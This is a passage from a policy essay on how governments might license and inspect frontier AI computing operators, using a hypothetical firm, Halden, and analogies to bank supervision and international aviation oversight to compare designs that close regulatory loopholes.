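A licensing requirement can reach further when it is tied to market access than when it is tied to ownership. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign company's model in the United States until the national body had certified it. The ban would work better on businesses than on individuals, who can get around blocks, but Thomas notes that businesses account for most of the use.

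The main drawback is conflict with other governments. If American inspectors claim authority over Halden's site in Country C, Country C may refuse them entry, and other countries may claim the same authority over their own companies' sites in the United States. The United States could respond to a refusal by restricting the whole group's American business until an adequate inspector could examine the foreign site. The Basel standards let a host country respond to a poorly supervised bank in the same way.

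The rule could miss sites that a group controls but does not own. If Halden sold the Country C site and signed a ten-year contract to use all the chips there, it would own nothing at the site but still decide what the chips ran. A test based on control of the computing would cover that contract, but not an independent local company that served the same customers.

### A privilege that operators cannot do without

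Most state banks came under federal oversight because they wanted deposit insurance, but Blair and Kushmeider describe how some states went on chartering banks that had no federal insurance and were supervised only by the state. Deposit insurance systems sponsored by Maryland and Ohio collapsed in the mid-1980s, and after that every state-chartered bank had to have federal insurance.

Fines alone might not persuade Halden to get a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that operated a frontier model without filing its yearly statement would owe $10,000 a day. An idle day costs Halden about $11 million, so the fine would be less than a thousandth of the cost of stopping. The penalty for violating an emergency order, up to $10 million a day for each violation, is closer to that cost.

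A government could instead withhold something that operators need:

| Privilege | Why it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Operators need new generations regularly, and the US controls exports | Operators keep the chips they already have, and rival suppliers may improve |
| Grid connection | A large site cannot hide its demand for power | Operators can generate their own power, and a state that wants the site may not refuse |
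| Federal contracts | The president could start without a new law | Operators with no government business lose nothing |

Thomas suggests that, before Congress passes anything, the executive branch could make federal purchasing conditional on compliance with safety standards. Restricting access to chips would put more pressure on most operators, but would take effect more slowly than withdrawing deposit insurance. A bank that lost its insurance would soon lose its depositors, whereas an operator cut off from new chips could run its old ones for years.

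The drawback is that the licensor would become very powerful. The same threat that makes Halden accept an inspection could make it cancel a contract that officials dislike. A severe penalty can also go unused, because an official may hesitate to idle $20 billion of equipment over a moderate flaw. Smaller steps would be easier to use. For example, Heim and colleagues propose that providers restrict individual customers that break the rules, which would let other customers keep working.

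### Recognition of foreign licensors that meet a common standard

Since BCCI's collapse, the Federal Reserve has had to judge a foreign bank's home supervisor before letting the bank open a branch. Trager and colleagues propose something similar for AI, on a worldwide scale:

1. Governments create an International AI Organization, which works with national regulators on minimum standards for AI firms, data centers and the regulators themselves.
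2. The organization certifies countries, not companies. It checks whether a country has adopted the standards in law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Participating countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.
4. To get certified, a country may have to put these trade bans in its own law.

The last step deals with a familiar weakness of international agreements, which is that each government would usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing a violator to another. If the bans were already law everywhere, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

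Aviation provides the main evidence. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's system of air safety oversight and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the international standard. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects.

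The aviation analogy is weaker for AI in some respects. An aircraft has to land where officials can stop it, while software crosses borders invisibly and may be hidden in an ordinary product. Governments broadly agree on preventing plane crashes, but the leading AI powers are rivals, and each may suspect inspectors of seeking trade secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore have national regulators, not the international body, deal with the companies. They also acknowledge that the stronger version of the agreement could unravel if one major market left.

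Auditors might also certify a country that has good laws but lax inspectors. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, tries to avoid this by testing whether a country's rules work in practice. For countries without enough experts, the new organization could provide its own monitors.

A simpler plan would be for each country to test its own companies' models and accept the others' results. Thomas reports that Google sees this as the lasting solution. Without a common standard and someone to check that each country applies it, governments would repeat the mistake of those that relied on Luxembourg to supervise BCCI.

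### The choices applied to Halden

In the table, a design choice "closes" a way out if Halden could then use that way out only by breaking the law or if a second official also failed. A choice "narrows" a way out if it makes using it harder or less rewarding. The entries are judgments, since nobody has tested these rules on operators.

| Choice | Closes | Narrows |
|---|---|---|
| One national licensor | Building in State B; early exit | Paper moves |
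| Federal minimum, with each site licensed by its own state | Early exit | Paper moves; building in State B |
| No change of licensor while findings are open | Early exit | None |
| Pooled levy | None | Soft treatment |
| Second examiner with right of entry | Soft treatment | Building in State B; early exit |
| Rotating or joint examinations | None | Soft treatment; building in State B |
| Licence tied to activity, covering the group | Paper moves; foreign site | Foreign sale |
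| Indispensable privilege | Running unlicensed | Foreign sale |
| Recognition only of adequate foreign licensors | Foreign sale | Foreign site |

Five of the seven ways to avoid strict oversight have only one remedy each. A second examiner addresses soft treatment, a group-wide licence addresses both moves made only on paper and foreign sites, a licence that carries a privilege operators cannot do without addresses unlicensed operation, and a test for foreign licensors addresses foreign sales. Any complete set of design choices must include these four.

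They leave Halden free to build in State B or exit early. A national licensor would close both options. So would a federal minimum combined with the second examiner, because no other licensor could take an existing site and federal examiners would enforce the minimum in State B. The smallest complete set therefore has five choices. Without the site in Country C, four would be enough, although Halden's customers could still rent computing abroad.

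Suppose federal examiners discover that contractors at the State B site can copy customers' models. State B considers the flaw minor, but the examiners can order a repair anyway. Halden cannot take the site to another licensor. If it moves the customers to Country C, the group's licence still applies there. If it sells the Country C site, the buyer cannot get new American chips or sell AI services to Americans unless Country C has an adequate licensor. If Halden ignores the order, it loses its supply of chips.

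Even then, the buyer in Country C could keep using the chips already there to train a model for people outside the participating countries. Only an agreement that included Country C, or conditions attached to the chips when they were first exported, could address that.

The set omits the pooled levy and rotating examinations because they make leniency less likely but do not prevent any of the seven moves. A levy would still be an inexpensive safeguard against a second Washington Mutual. The set also omits the ban on switching while findings are open, which is unnecessary as long as operators cannot switch at all. That raises the question of whether they should be able to.

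### The case for leaving some choice

A second licensor lets an operator apply elsewhere when the first is unreasonable. Red tape cost society $3 million a year in the earlier banking example, and a single month of pointless delay would cost Halden about a hundred times as much. The risk of political misuse is another reason to have a second licensor. If one federal agency issued every licence, a company that displeased the administration would have nowhere else to apply.

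States also try things that the federal government has not. Blair and Kushmeider credit state-chartered banks with introducing interest-bearing checking accounts, automatic teller machines, home equity loans and adjustable-rate mortgages. Adjustable-rate mortgages also show the risk, because Countrywide moved to the OTS to protect a variant of them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft of the federal AI bill borrowed heavily from recent laws in California and New York and a similar one in Illinois. If all three laws stay in force, regulators could eventually learn whether Illinois's audit requirement makes a difference.

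Having several licensors also limits the damage from one agency's mistake. A single national licensor that misunderstood a security flaw would miss it at every site in the country. Without a second set of inspectors, there would also be no comparison that might reveal the error, like the one alternating examinations provided in banking.

The federal minimum would keep most of these benefits, which a single national licensor would lose. States could add requirements, and their inspectors would catch flaws that federal inspectors missed. Federal examiners should be able to enforce only the minimum. Otherwise they would become a national licensor in practice, and the states' licences would mean little.

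This design still gives an operator no way to leave an unreasonable state regulator. Congress could add one by letting an operator move a site to a federal licence if it had no open findings and both agencies had just examined it together. That would make early exit possible again, so the ban on switching while findings are open would become necessary after all, bringing the set to six choices. The extra rule seems worth having, because section 612 already provides a model and the rule would rarely affect a well-run operator.

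Staffing is the weak point of any design that relies on states. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than many states could justify for one or two sites. States could agree to share inspectors, much as groups of them agreed in the 1980s to let in one another's bank companies. A state that neither shared inspectors nor hired its own would probably end up accepting the operator's own report, as State B does.
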